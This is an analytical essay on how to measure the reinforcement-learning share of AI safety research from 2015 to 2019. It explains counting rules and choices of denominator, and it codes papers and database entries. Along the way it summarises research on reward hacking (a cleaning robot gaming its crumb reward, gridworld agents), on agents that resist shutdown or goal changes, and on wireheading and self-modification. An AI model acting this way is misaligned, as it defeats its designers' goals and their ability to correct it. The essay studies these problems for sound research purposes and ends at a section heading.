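# Measuring the reinforcement-learning share of AI safety research, 2015 to 2019

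## What the question means and what is needed to answer it

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to build them so that they do not. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, date its modern, more experimental phase from shortly after 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. People looking back on the first years of that phase, 2015 to 2019, often say that safety researchers worked mainly on reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn more of a numerical reward. They usually mean this as a criticism. Large language models, which came to dominate AI soon afterwards, learn first by predicting text, so a field that had focused on reinforcement-learning agents would have prepared for the wrong kind of system.

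Jan Leike, who worked on safety at the AI laboratory DeepMind and later co-led the alignment team at OpenAI, gave one version of this history in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). A few years earlier, he wrote, human-level AI had seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch in a wide range of games. Such agents would have pursued simple scores, such as survival or victory, and would have known little about human values. *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, an essay on the disaster scenarios that two early safety organisations had made popular, gives a more hostile version. It calls reinforcement learning the scenarios' "fundamental architectural assumption". According to the essay, whenever a critic offered an easy fix, defenders changed the scenario so that reinforcement learning controlled the AI.

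Leike describes what people expected future AI to look like, and the essay describes a premise in their arguments. Neither counts research. Someone can expect reinforcement-learning agents to arrive and still spend the year proving theorems or studying image classifiers. A count can test the narrower claim that work on such agents made up more than half of safety research between 2015 and 2019.

### Learning from reward

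Reinforcement learning (RL) can be illustrated with a cleaning robot in a room with six crumbs on the floor. At each step the robot can move to another square, suck up one crumb or tip out its bin. A run lasts eighteen steps, and the robot receives a reward of one point for each crumb it sucks up. At first it acts at random. After every run the training program makes the choices that came before a high total more likely, and over thousands of runs the robot learns to clean the room in twelve steps, using six to move and six to suck up the crumbs, for six points. If in some run it happens to use one of the six remaining steps to tip out its bin, it can suck up five of the same crumbs again and finish with eleven points and one crumb still on the floor. The training program makes this behavior more likely too, because the reward counts crumbs sucked up, although the designer wanted a clean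 floor.

Most machine learning works differently from reinforcement learning (RL). *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) makes the usual distinction between systems that learn from a body of data and RL agents, which learn from the feedback that follows their own actions in the real world or in a simulator. A footnote adds that learning from data is a special case of RL. A counting rule based on the mathematics alone could therefore include nearly all of machine learning, so it makes more sense to classify projects by the kind of system they study.

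In deep RL, a neural network with many layers chooses the actions. A table listing the best action for every position would be enough for the cleaning robot, but a video game has far too many possible screens for a table. The network instead computes an action from the picture, and training adjusts the network. Burden et al.'s list of neural network successes after 2012 includes human-level play in most Atari games and victories over a world champion at Go and the world champion team at the video game Dota 2.

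These results fitted an older theory. During the 2000s, as Burden et al. tell it, safety thinkers had come to model advanced AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value, and the model gave worrying results. Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running, to gather resources and to resist changes to the goal. Nate Soares and colleagues analysed an agent with a shutdown button and found no satisfactory value to put on being switched off. If the value is too low, the agent resists. If it is too high, the agent provokes its overseers into pressing the button, and an agent that is indifferent has reason to take large risks. An RL agent, which learns to maximise expected reward, was the closest thing in a laboratory to the agent in these arguments, and unlike the theoretical one it was available for experiments. (Burden et al. also note a reason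 for doubt: humans do not obviously maximise anything, so a generally intelligent system need not do so either.)

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), with Leike as lead author, shows how the concern turned into technical work. It proposes a research programme that aims to address problems like the tipped-out bin by replacing handwritten rewards with learned ones. The designer trains a model to predict what the user wants, then uses its predictions as the reward for training an RL agent. The programme rests partly on the assumption that learning other people's intentions cannot be very hard, since most humans manage it.

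### Who did the research

Very few people worked on AI safety at the start of the period. According to Farquhar (2017), *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a guest post on the site of the research group AI Impacts, the field in 2014 consisted largely of two organisations. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford worked on broad strategic questions and did limited technical research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, followed a technical agenda with little emphasis on deep learning. At the end of 2016 MIRI was still the largest technical group, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. DeepMind probably came second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, and Farquhar estimated roughly one each at OpenAI and Google Brain. University researchers worked on many different topics, funded mostly through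 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that ran grant competitions.

New organisations kept appearing. *Timeline of AI safety* lists several founded between 2013 and 2022, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the nonprofit Ought, and policy bodies such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In a field this small, the date of a count matters. Most of DeepMind's safety researchers joined at the end of 2016, so the team would make up a larger share of a staff list from that December than of a list of work finished that year.

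### The share as a fraction

The RL share is a fraction:

RL share = work on RL agents ÷ all safety work in a stated list

The numerator needs a rule for which projects count as reinforcement learning (RL). A strict count includes only projects that study an RL agent, a broad count adds work on inferring rewards and on purely mathematical agents, and a keyword count includes every project whose title or abstract contains "reinforcement learning". The choice matters because some work is hard to classify. Soares and colleagues analysed the shutdown button without training any system. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, described the main subject of his research in a talk as deep RL in environments with humans in them, but according to the introduction to the same talk, he was looking for ways to specify good behaviour other than reward functions.

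The denominator is a count taken from a list of AI safety research, and a list that includes policy or economics as well as technical work will give a smaller share. The share also depends on the unit counted. The table below describes an invented field of ten technical projects, the first three of which study RL agents.

| Project | What it studies | Papers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An RL agent that plays video games | 8 | $200,000 |
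| 2 | A simulated robot that learns by RL | 6 | $150,000 |
| 3 | An RL agent that asks a human for help | 4 | $250,000 |
| 4 | Attacks on an image classifier | 3 | $300,000 |
| 5 | Explanations of an image classifier's output | 2 | $200,000 |
| 6 | Errors in a program that predicts text | 2 | $250,000 |
| 7 | Proofs about programs that reason about themselves | 1 | $350,000 |
| 8 | Confidence estimates in medical diagnosis | 1 | $300,000 |
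| 9 | Verification of aircraft software | 2 | $400,000 |
| 10 | Inferring drivers' goals from recorded trips | 1 | $600,000 |
| Total | | 30 | $3,000,000 |

RL accounts for 3 of this field's 10 projects (30%), 18 of its 30 papers (60%), and $600,000 of its $3 million budget (20%). The claim that the field worked mainly on RL agents is therefore true only if we count papers.

All three figures come from one formula. Give each project *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, and let *r*ᵢ be 1 if the project studies an RL agent and 0 if it does not (or a fraction, for a project that studies several kinds of system). Then

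RL share = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ ÷ Σ *w*ᵢ

where the weight is 1 for a count of projects, the number of papers for a count of papers, and the cost for a count of money. When every *r*ᵢ is 0 or 1, the same quantity equals the share by project multiplied by the average weight of an RL project and divided by the average weight of all projects. In the invented field an RL project yields six papers against an average of three, which doubles 30% to 60%. It costs $200,000 against an average of $300,000, which cuts 30% to 20%. So when two measures disagree about the same list under the same counting rule, the reason is always that RL projects are larger or smaller than the average project on one of them. That is something a reader can go and check. Simulated agents need no laboratory and few staff, for instance, and might produce papers cheaply.

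A single decision can also move the measures by very different amounts. Project 10 infers what drivers want from how they drive. The strict count excludes it because it trains no agent, but the broad count includes it. Including it raises the share by project from 30% to 40% and the share by paper from 60% to 63%. The share by money doubles from 20% to 40% because the project is expensive. Real lists from these years are often short enough for this to happen. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which measures how safety papers were divided among topics from 2020 to 2025, marks its shares as unstable for any year with fewer than fifty papers.

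### What each version answers

Counts of projects and papers show what people worked on, but paper counts include only work they finished and chose to publish. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field by a former OpenAI researcher, mentions a long document from around 2018 in which Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued that progress would come from scaling up computation. Amodei never released it, so a count of papers would omit it, whatever its influence inside the company.

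Funding data cover what funders paid for, which depends on what applicants requested and the terms offered. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the foundation's account of its contribution to FLI's first competition, reports that finalists heard that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. The foundation suspected that this pressure on budgets helped drive away some strong applicants, and that this was part of the reason deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. A low RL share of the grants could therefore reflect their size as much as anyone's view of RL.

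Research agendas record what researchers said the field should do, but practice could quickly diverge from them. According to *What just happened?*, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had three related proposals around 2018 for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for a human to judge unaided, but the engineering they took up had little to do with the theoretical case for those proposals. They trained systems on human feedback, starting with agents that learned simple behaviours in toy environments and soon moving to language models. Counting agendas could therefore give a different reinforcement-learning share from counting papers, even for the same few people in the same year.

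### The records

No complete list of safety research from the period exists, and each surviving record covers only part of it. The FLI rounds of 2015 and 2018 cover grants to individual projects, and the 2015 round chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. Farquhar's overview covers the funding of whole organisations from 2014 to the start of 2017. For papers, a yearly review written for donors compared each safety organisation's output with its budget at the end of every year from 2016 to 2019. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018) summarised new work almost every week from 9 April 2018, so it covers just under the last twenty-one months of the period. A separate overview of public alignment work covers 2019 and some work from 2018. The agendas date from throughout the period, and each gives the views of the people who signed it.

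## Deciding which projects count as research on reinforcement-learning agents

To count the reinforcement-learning projects in these records, someone has to read about each project and decide whether it belongs in the numerator. Social scientists call this coding, and the coder assigns each item to a category by a written rule. The rule has to be explicit because safety researchers may use "reinforcement learning" to describe the system they study, the method they use to train it, the mathematics they use to model it, or an example they mention in passing.

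### Four meanings of "RL"

The research object is the kind of system whose behaviour a project studies or tries to make safe. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to beat simulated robots that had learned by RL to play two-player games such as sumo. In one game, the robot had to run past a blocker to a finish line. A blocker trained to beat it never stood up, yet won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the robot, the robot won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning almost entirely by confusing the robot rather than obstructing it. The project studied how RL agents fail and could not have been done without them, so its research object is RL agents.

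*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) also studies agents of this kind. The agents played Atari games or controlled simulated robots, and their reward was learned from people's choices between pairs of clips one or two seconds long. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small grid environments with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. Two deep RL agents learned to collect the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score wherever reward and score differed.

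A project can study RL agents without training any. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked whether an agent will learn to avoid being interrupted if a human keeps stepping in. They compared two standard RL algorithms. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will choose the best action next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, which a human may have forced. They proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning still converges on the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, and that Sarsa does so after a simple change.

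Some projects use RL only as a training method. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a passage, trained a model to predict those choices, and used RL to adjust the language model GPT-2 towards text with a higher predicted score. The system under study is a language model, and the question of how to make it write what people want would be the same if the researchers had adjusted it without RL.

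Other projects use the mathematics of RL without training anything by RL. The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the chances of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) described a game in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. They proved that finding the best pair of strategies amounts to solving an MDP in which part of the state is hidden. In their experiments, the robot watched a route through a grid and worked out which squares the human valued. Inferring the reward someone seems to pursue from their behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The robot then used the inferred reward to plan its own route, without trial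 and error.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents further from anything a laboratory could build. These idealised agents can rewrite their own decision rule or goals. The authors proved that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges the future by its present goals. They call their framework "general reinforcement learning", but an agent in it can have any goal that a utility function can express, and maximising a reward signal is just one special case.

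Finally, a paper may use RL as an illustration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce their problem with a vacuum robot that behaves like the one with the crumbs. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses RL in an analogy with the theory of computation. It compares supervised learning, which imitates answers people supply, to problems a judge can solve directly, and RL to problems where the judge can only check a solution. To tackle still harder problems, the paper proposes having two AI agents argue about a question in short turns while a human decides which gave the most true and useful information.

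### The three rules as a procedure

A coder can apply the strict, broad and keyword counts together by writing down the research object in a few words and then answering five questions.

1. Does the title or abstract contain the phrase "reinforcement learning"? If yes, the project enters the keyword count. The phrase counts inside "inverse reinforcement learning", but the abbreviation "RL" alone does not. For an article without an abstract, use the subtitle and the first paragraph.
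2. When the research object is in use, do its actions change the situation it faces next? If no, the project is outside the strict count; go to question 4.
3. Do the researchers train the research object by RL, or analyse it as something that learns by RL? If yes, the project enters both the strict and the broad count, and the coder can stop. If no, it is outside the strict count.
4. Does the project develop or test a way to infer a reward from people's behaviour or judgements? If yes, it enters the broad count.
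5. Do its main results concern an agent that the authors themselves model with an MDP or similar mathematics? If yes, it enters the broad count. If the answers to questions 4 and 5 are both no, it does not.

"Similar mathematics" means any model in which an agent acts over several steps to maximize its total or final score. That includes MDPs with hidden states, the framework of Everitt and colleagues, and games in which players take turns.

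Two papers clearly do not count as research on reinforcement-learning agents. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), from MIRI, presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For instance, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that some remote digit of π is a 7. The authors imagine traders who bet against these probabilities, and they require that no efficient betting strategy can earn unlimited profits at limited risk. The traders act over many steps, but they serve to test the probabilities, and the authors state that the algorithm itself does not make decisions. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes how to generate pictures that strongly activate chosen parts of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, to learn what those parts respond to. It does not count because nothing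 in it acts in an environment or infers a reward.

An abstract is enough for question 1 but often not for questions 2 and 3. From the abstract of the debate paper, which proposes to train agents by having them play against each other, a coder would expect trained debaters. In the experiment, two players tried to convince a program that a handwritten digit was, say, a 5 or an 8 by revealing one pixel at a time. The program had learned to recognise digits from labelled examples, and the players chose pixels by searching ahead through possible continuations of the game, with no training at all. (The method worked well. From six random pixels the program recognised 59.4% of the digits, and from six pixels chosen in a debate it picked the right answer for 88.9%.)

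The table gives the verdict on each of the ten papers.

| Paper | Research object | Strict | Broad | Keyword | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Agents that play Atari games or control simulated robots | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agents learn by RL from predicted human choices |
| Orseau and Armstrong | Agents that a human can interrupt | Yes | Yes | Yes | The proofs concern RL algorithms, though nobody trains an agent |
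| Leike and colleagues | Agents in grid environments | Yes | Yes | Yes | The tests are RL tasks, and two deep RL agents take them |
| Gleave and colleagues | Simulated robots in two-player games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attacker and victim both learn by RL |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | A robot that helps a human whose reward it does not know | No | Yes | Yes | The robot infers a reward and plans; the phrase occurs only as part of "inverse reinforcement learning" |
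| Everitt and colleagues | Idealised agents that can rewrite themselves | No | Yes | Yes | The agents calculate the best action for any utility function |
| Ziegler and colleagues | A language model | No | Yes | Yes | RL is the training method; the project infers a reward from human choices |
| Irving and colleagues | A system that answers questions | No | Yes | No | The debate is a turn-taking game; the abstract does not contain the phrase |
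| Garrabrant and colleagues | An algorithm that estimates probabilities in mathematics | No | No | No | The algorithm takes no actions and infers no reward |
| *Feature Visualization* | An image classifier | No | No | No | The classifier only labels pictures |
| Total | | 4 | 8 | 7 | |

We chose these ten papers to test the rules, so the totals don't measure the field's RL share. They do show how much the choice of rule can matter, since the RL share of the ten papers is 40%, 80% or 70% depending on the rule.

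Three of the strict verdicts are open to dispute. The strict count excludes Ziegler and colleagues' paper because the answer to question 2 is no. Their model writes one short passage, receives one reward for it, and gets its next prompt from a fixed collection whatever it wrote. One could argue for including the paper, since its abstract presents the work as a step towards making RL "practical and safe for real-world tasks", and a language model can be described as an agent whose actions are words and whose situation is the text so far. But including it would also work against the purpose of the count, because an early safety experiment on a language model would then count as support for the complaint that the field neglected such models.

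The debate paper is harder to classify. If we treat the debate as the environment, each statement changes what the next speaker faces, and the proposed training resembles the self-play that produced champion Go programs. The classification in the table is based on what the system does in use. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the system can answer the question without holding a debate.

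Everitt and colleagues' paper is best classified by comparing it with Orseau and Armstrong's, since both consist of proofs about agents. Orseau and Armstrong study how particular learning rules respond to interruptions, whereas Everitt and colleagues study how agents that already know how to pick the best action, given their beliefs and goals, would modify themselves. A coder could justify a yes by citing the paper's example of an RL agent that is supposed to play chess but finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one it always satisfies, but under the procedure this example counts only as an illustration.

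The keyword search includes three projects here that the strict count excludes, and it misses none. A full-text search would also wrongly include the debate paper, which mentions RL in its analogy.

### Single labels, several labels and fractions

The procedure records RL separately from everything else. Many classifications instead give each project one label from a list such as "robustness", "interpretability" and "reinforcement learning". This can hide a lot of RL work, because the list mixes kinds of system with kinds of problem. The paper by Gleave and colleagues is about robustness, because it studies attacks, and about RL, because the systems under attack are RL agents. A coder who can give only one label has to leave out one of these facts. The same difficulty arises with the gridworlds paper, since half of its eight environments test robustness. Recording the kind of system and the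 kind of problem in separate columns avoids this.

If a coder can give several labels, both papers count under RL and under robustness. This works for measuring how much safety research involved RL agents, but the shares no longer add up to 100%, and readers may mistake overlapping groups for separate ones. All four papers in the strict count would carry the RL label, and two would also carry the robustness label. This would not mean that RL received twice as much attention as robustness, because the robustness papers are RL papers too.

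Dividing a project into fractions keeps the total at 100% when it has more than one research object. Suppose a $300,000 grant funds tests of a warning system on one RL agent and two image classifiers. If the coder labels the grant by its most common research object, RL receives nothing. If the coder uses several labels and counts the full grant under each, RL receives $300,000. If each object gets an equal part, RL receives $100,000. Equal parts are easy for someone else to reproduce, but they mislead when the work was uneven, for example if the RL agent was a robot that used most of the budget. Where a proposal or paper shows how the effort was divided, the coder should use that division and record it.

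Coders should not use fractional scores to express doubt about whether a paper counts. Giving half a point to each of the three disputed papers would raise the strict total from 4 to 5.5, although none of them is half about an RL agent. Reporting a total of 4, with a range of 4 to 7 if the disputed verdicts were reversed, is more informative. A second coder can then classify the same papers independently to show how often such disputes arise.

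### When the mathematics fits everything

Question 5 asks how the authors themselves model their agent. The restriction matters because a sufficiently general model can describe almost any project. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, a literature survey written at Berkeley, shows how far this can go. It covers six approaches and then recasts all of them as versions of the human-robot game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues:

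- In IRL, the human first acts as usual while the robot watches, and then the robot acts on the reward it has inferred.
- Inverse reward design has the human write down a rough reward, which the robot treats as a clue to the real one.
- Learning from preferences, the method of Christiano and colleagues, has the robot ask which of two clips is better.
- In imitation learning, the human demonstrates and the robot copies.
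- Iterated distillation and amplification repeats the imitation many times. The human breaks hard tasks into parts that the system can already do, and the system learns to imitate the whole process.
- In debate, the human's verdicts tell the robot something about human values.

The translation is useful because it lets Carroll compare what each approach assumes about people. For example, IRL assumes that the human behaves as if nobody were watching, whereas a human in the full game has a reason to teach. Christiano and colleagues had already remarked that their method could be seen as an instance of the game.

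As a counting rule, though, it would put all six approaches, including imitation, in the broad count and give an RL share of 100%. It would also hide differences that matter for coding. In debate, one debater wins when the other loses, whereas the human and robot in the original game share a single reward, so Carroll has to treat the two debaters as one player to make debate fit. Elsewhere, the same survey lists debate among the methods based on imitation, although Irving and colleagues propose to train the debaters by competition.

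The result also depends on which approaches Carroll chose. The survey covers only work that treats AI systems as maximisers of expected utility and trains them on data from humans, so it excludes research on logic or on the internal workings of image classifiers. Carroll warns that it is not comprehensive. A reader who treated it as a list of all safety research in 2018 would be using a denominator made up of projects selected partly because they fit the model.

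Everitt and colleagues give the general reason why such translations succeed. For any rule for choosing actions, we can define a utility function that gives maximum utility when the latest action is the one the rule prescribes, and none otherwise. The rule is then optimal for that utility function. The same construction works on GoogLeNet. If we call the picture an observation and the label an action, and award one point whenever the label is the one GoogLeNet would give, the classifier becomes a perfect reward-maximising agent. We learn nothing about GoogLeNet from this, because we built the reward from its behaviour. If a system passed question 5 whenever an MDP *could* describe it, both clear negatives in the table would become positives, and the broad count would rise from eight papers to all ten.

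### Coding old work by later categories

Categories also change over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a book-length overview of the field, describes Christiano and colleagues' method under "reward learning", together with inverse reward design and the human-robot game. Six years later, the same line of work was treated as part of the history of chatbots. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) cites a 2018 paper on agents that learned Atari games from human preferences and demonstrations, along with the GPT-2 experiments of Ziegler and colleagues.

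Both classifications are reasonable for their purposes, but they would produce different counts. A coder who knows that preference learning later became a standard way to train language models may file the Atari work under "language models" and so lower the RL share. But the stated aim of that work in 2017 was to communicate goals to RL systems, and the systems it trained played video games. A coder who thinks of everything before 2020 as the RL era may make the opposite mistake and count the GPT-2 paper as RL because of its date and vocabulary, even though the research was on a language model.

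To avoid both mistakes, coders should identify the research object from what the researchers built or analysed at the time, and record it before looking at how later authors cite the work. Useful later categories can go in a separate column. Coders also can't simply borrow an official list of topics from the period. In 2017 Leike and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked a general consensus on its research problems. They also left interpretability, formal verification and reward learning out of their own test suite because these were harder to turn into grid environments. A coder who used the suite's eight gridworld problems as a list of safety topics would have no category for several kinds of non-RL work.

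Hindsight can also change the denominator. The opening of *Feature Visualization* notes that people increasingly want neural networks to be interpretable but mentions no danger from AI. A coder who now considers interpretability a branch of safety research will probably include the article, which lowers the RL share, but one who includes only work presented as safety research at the time may leave it out.

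## Choosing the list of safety research to divide by

The choice of denominator can change the RL share as much as the choice of counting rule. In the invented field of ten projects, three studied RL agents. Someone compiling a list of safety research might leave out four of the others (attacking image classifiers, explaining image classifiers, estimating confidence in medical diagnosis and verifying aircraft software) on the grounds that people would have done this work even if nobody worried about advanced AI. That raises the strict share from 30% to 50%. Keeping all ten and adding ten policy projects lowers it to 15%. Switching from the strict to the broad count of the original ten raised the share only from 30% to 40%.

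### Motive, topic and organisation

Whoever compiles the list can decide what counts as safety research by the motive for the work, its topic, or the organisation that produced it.

A motive test counts only work that people did because they worried about the dangers of advanced AI. It favours agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason and decide, because few people would do this work for any other reason. It excludes most work on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, because companies and security researchers have their own reasons to study them.

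A topic test starts from a list of problems and counts any work that addresses one of them as safety research. Studies of the wider academic literature more or less have to use this kind of test, since nobody can ask thousands of authors about their motives. The result depends on which problems are listed. Including "robustness" adds a large literature on image classifiers, and including "safe exploration" (keeping an RL agent from doing damage while it learns) adds work from robotics.

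An organisation test counts everything published by a fixed set of institutions as safety research. It's the easiest test to apply, but it misses safety research from ordinary universities and includes the many papers from laboratories like OpenAI that have nothing to do with safety.

| Kind of work | Motive test | Topic test | Organisation test | Effect on the strict RL share if admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
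| Adversarial examples for image classifiers | Mostly drops it | Admits it if robustness is on the list | Admits DeepMind's, drops most universities' | Lowers it |
| Safe robotics | Mostly drops it | Admits it | Admits only what the chosen institutions publish | Raises it if most of the robots learn by RL |
| Agent foundations | Admits it | Admits it only if the list has a place for it | Admits it, mainly through MIRI | Lowers it |
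| Policy | Admits it, unless the list is technical only | Drops it from a technical list | Admits it | Lowers it |

### The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database

The best documented list from the period is Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (December 2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors compare safety organisations and to provide a starting point for later reviews of the field.

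Their main test is whether a paper is "directly motivated by" the challenge of making transformative AI turn out well, and the paper must also contribute something to that challenge. It need not mention transformative AI, but they exclude it if its authors would probably have written it without that concern. They therefore generally leave out articles on the safety of self-driving cars and include those on the foundations of decision theory. A paper must also have real safety content and address researchers rather than the public. They set a low bar for quality and do not require peer review.

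In the comments under the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Riedel explained that "motivation" meant that the topic was unusually likely to lead to safety results later, and did not refer to an author's private feelings. The rule was a compromise, because the compilers could not judge the importance of papers and there was far too much safety-relevant work to include it all. They also did not want to penalise researchers at institutions where talk of transformative AI would seem strange.

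Jacob, a commenter who had co-written one of the papers under discussion, objected that the rule favoured known organisations in practice. The database included AugMix, a robustness paper with DeepMind co-authors, but left out a paper on common image corruptions that had the same first author, came out the same year and had four times as many citations. It also listed much of DeepMind's work on adversarial robustness but omitted university papers on nearly the same topics. Riedel added the missing papers but expected to drop them at the next review, and said that a consistent rule would drop most of DeepMind's robustness papers too.

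Jacob's objection seems right. Including all robustness work would lower the RL share, because most of that work concerns classifiers, and excluding all of it would raise the share. The published database includes only some robustness work, so its denominator partly depends on which organisations the compilers knew about.

The motive test is also hard for outsiders to apply. For *RAFT*, a set of text-classification tasks for language models, Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) gave crowd workers the full inclusion rule and 50 labelled examples, then asked them to classify 100 more entries. The majority answer of five workers scored 0.609 on F1, which penalises both wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions and equals 1 for perfect agreement with the database. GPT-3 scored 0.656, and always giving the more common answer scored 0.344. Riedel wrote in documentation printed with the paper that the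 compilers had "undoubtedly made mistakes" in applying their own criteria.

### What the database covers

Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage of one part of the field: formal work by 17 safety organisations from 2016 to 2020. Formal work here means articles, books, white papers and manuscripts, as opposed to web posts. This part contains about 360 items. They asked the organisations for lists of their output, and almost all replied. About 570 other items cover earlier years, web posts and authors elsewhere, much less completely. (Comparing the database with an independently compiled list would give a rough idea of how much both missed.)

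For 2019 the database has 73 formal technical papers from safety organisations and 92 from all organisations. Riedel and Deibel also give a figure of 125 for a count that includes web content. Their wording could mean 125 web items alone, which would bring the full technical list for 2019 to 217 items, or 125 items in total.

These totals differ enough that the choice between them can determine whether RL had a majority. Suppose that 37 of the 73 papers from safety organisations, just over half, studied RL agents. If none of the other items studied them, those 37 papers would make up 40% of the 92, 30% of a list of 125 and 17% of a list of 217.

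The database doesn't show whether the real number is near 37, because it has no category for RL. It divides safety research only into technical work, on the design and understanding of AI systems, and "meta" work, such as forecasting, governance and policy. Riedel and Deibel hoped a later version would have finer categories.

### Coding the entries

The database is available as a spreadsheet, so coding its entries to get an RL share is simple, if slow:

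1. Save a dated copy, since the compilers add and remove papers.
2. Keep the entries tagged as technical safety, and set aside those tagged as ambiguous.
3. Select the years, and put web posts in a separate list.
4. Answer the five questions from the previous section for each entry.
5. Work out the share for safety organisations alone and for all organisations, then repeat both with the ambiguous entries included.

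A small public sample shows how much the choices in steps 2 and 3 matter. Alex and colleagues chose 50 examples for their crowd workers at random from the entries, including ones that Riedel and Deibel had rejected, and these examples are available as *TAI safety research*. Thirteen of the 50 have the safety label and a date from 2016 to 2019. The sample does not mark which are technical, so the table uses Riedel and Deibel's definitions. The strict verdicts are based on the abstracts or opening paragraphs in the sample.

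| ID | Title | Year | Format | Kind | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification | 2018 | Post | Technical | No |
| 13 | Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability | 2019 | Formal | Technical | Yes |
| 20 | Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice | 2018 | Formal | Technical | Yes |
| 22 | Forecasting Transformative AI | 2019 | Formal | Meta | No |
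| 33 | Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning | 2016 | Formal | Technical | No |
| 35 | Backup utility functions as a fail-safe AI technique | 2016 | Formal | Technical | No |
| 36 | Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning | 2019 | Formal | Technical | No |
| 38 | A general model of safety-oriented AI development | 2018 | Post | Technical | No |
| 39 | The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics | 2019 | Formal | Meta | No |
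| 43 | Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior | 2018 | Post | Technical | No |
| 45 | The race for an artificial general intelligence | 2019 | Formal | Meta | No |
| 48 | AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible | 2018 | Post | Meta | No |
| 49 | What is ambitious value learning? | 2018 | Post | Technical | No |

Two of the 13 items study RL agents, a share of 15%. Leaving out the four meta items raises the share to two of nine, or 22%. Leaving out the four technical posts as well raises it to two of five, or 40%.

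Entry 33 is open to dispute. The paper is about agents that tamper with their own reward sensor, and it proposes what it calls an alternative to RL, in which the agent treats the reward as evidence about what it should value. Counting it as RL would raise the last figure from 40% to 60%.

The motive test matters just as much. The abstract of entry 20 is about RL agents that already work alongside people and doesn't mention transformative AI. A stricter compiler might decide that the paper would have been written anyway, which leaves one RL paper out of four, or 25%. Riedel and Deibel rejected two papers on training more capable RL agents (IDs 8 and 29), both with co-authors from OpenAI. A compiler who admitted them for that reason would have four RL papers out of seven, or 57%.

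Thirteen entries are far too few to estimate the share for the whole field. The full database would give steadier figures, but it would still require all of these decisions, as well as a choice of starting year. The sample includes two safety entries from 2015, a year the database did not try to cover fully. One is a formal technical paper on self-improving agents (ID 19), and including it lowers the share from two of five (40%) to two of six (33%).

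### Several versions of one paper

A project often appears first as a preprint, then as a conference paper, and sometimes as a journal article. Counting each version separately inflates the share of whichever subfield publishes the most versions per project. Suppose a list covers ten projects, four of them on RL agents. If each of those four appears twice and the other six once, the RL share rises from 40% to 57%.

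Searching for identical titles catches most duplicates. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) traced 141,961 computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017. It found that 66% were later published under the same title and 11% under a different one, so a title search would miss about one published preprint in seven. One medical imaging paper had four titles in four versions. Comparing authors as well as titles helps, and for a list of a few hundred papers a person can check the doubtful pairs.

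Riedel knew of no duplicates in the database, but duplicates are harder to rule out among posts. Entry 11 is a reposted article by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which Shah included in a series on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research. A list that also contained the original would count the article twice.

### Which year a paper belongs to

Riedel and Deibel date a preprint by its first appearance, then change the date when it comes out in a journal or conference. Entry 13 was public in June 2018 but is dated 2019, which affects a yearly trend but not a total for the whole period. The change moves other papers out of the period. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory, was available by 2017, but the database lists it under 2020, when it was formally published. Because it is not about RL agents, leaving it out slightly raises the RL share.

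The compilers kept this convention because finding the first public date of every published article by hand would have taken too long. That date is better for counting what people worked on in a given year, and it is easy to find for papers with a preprint.

### Blog posts

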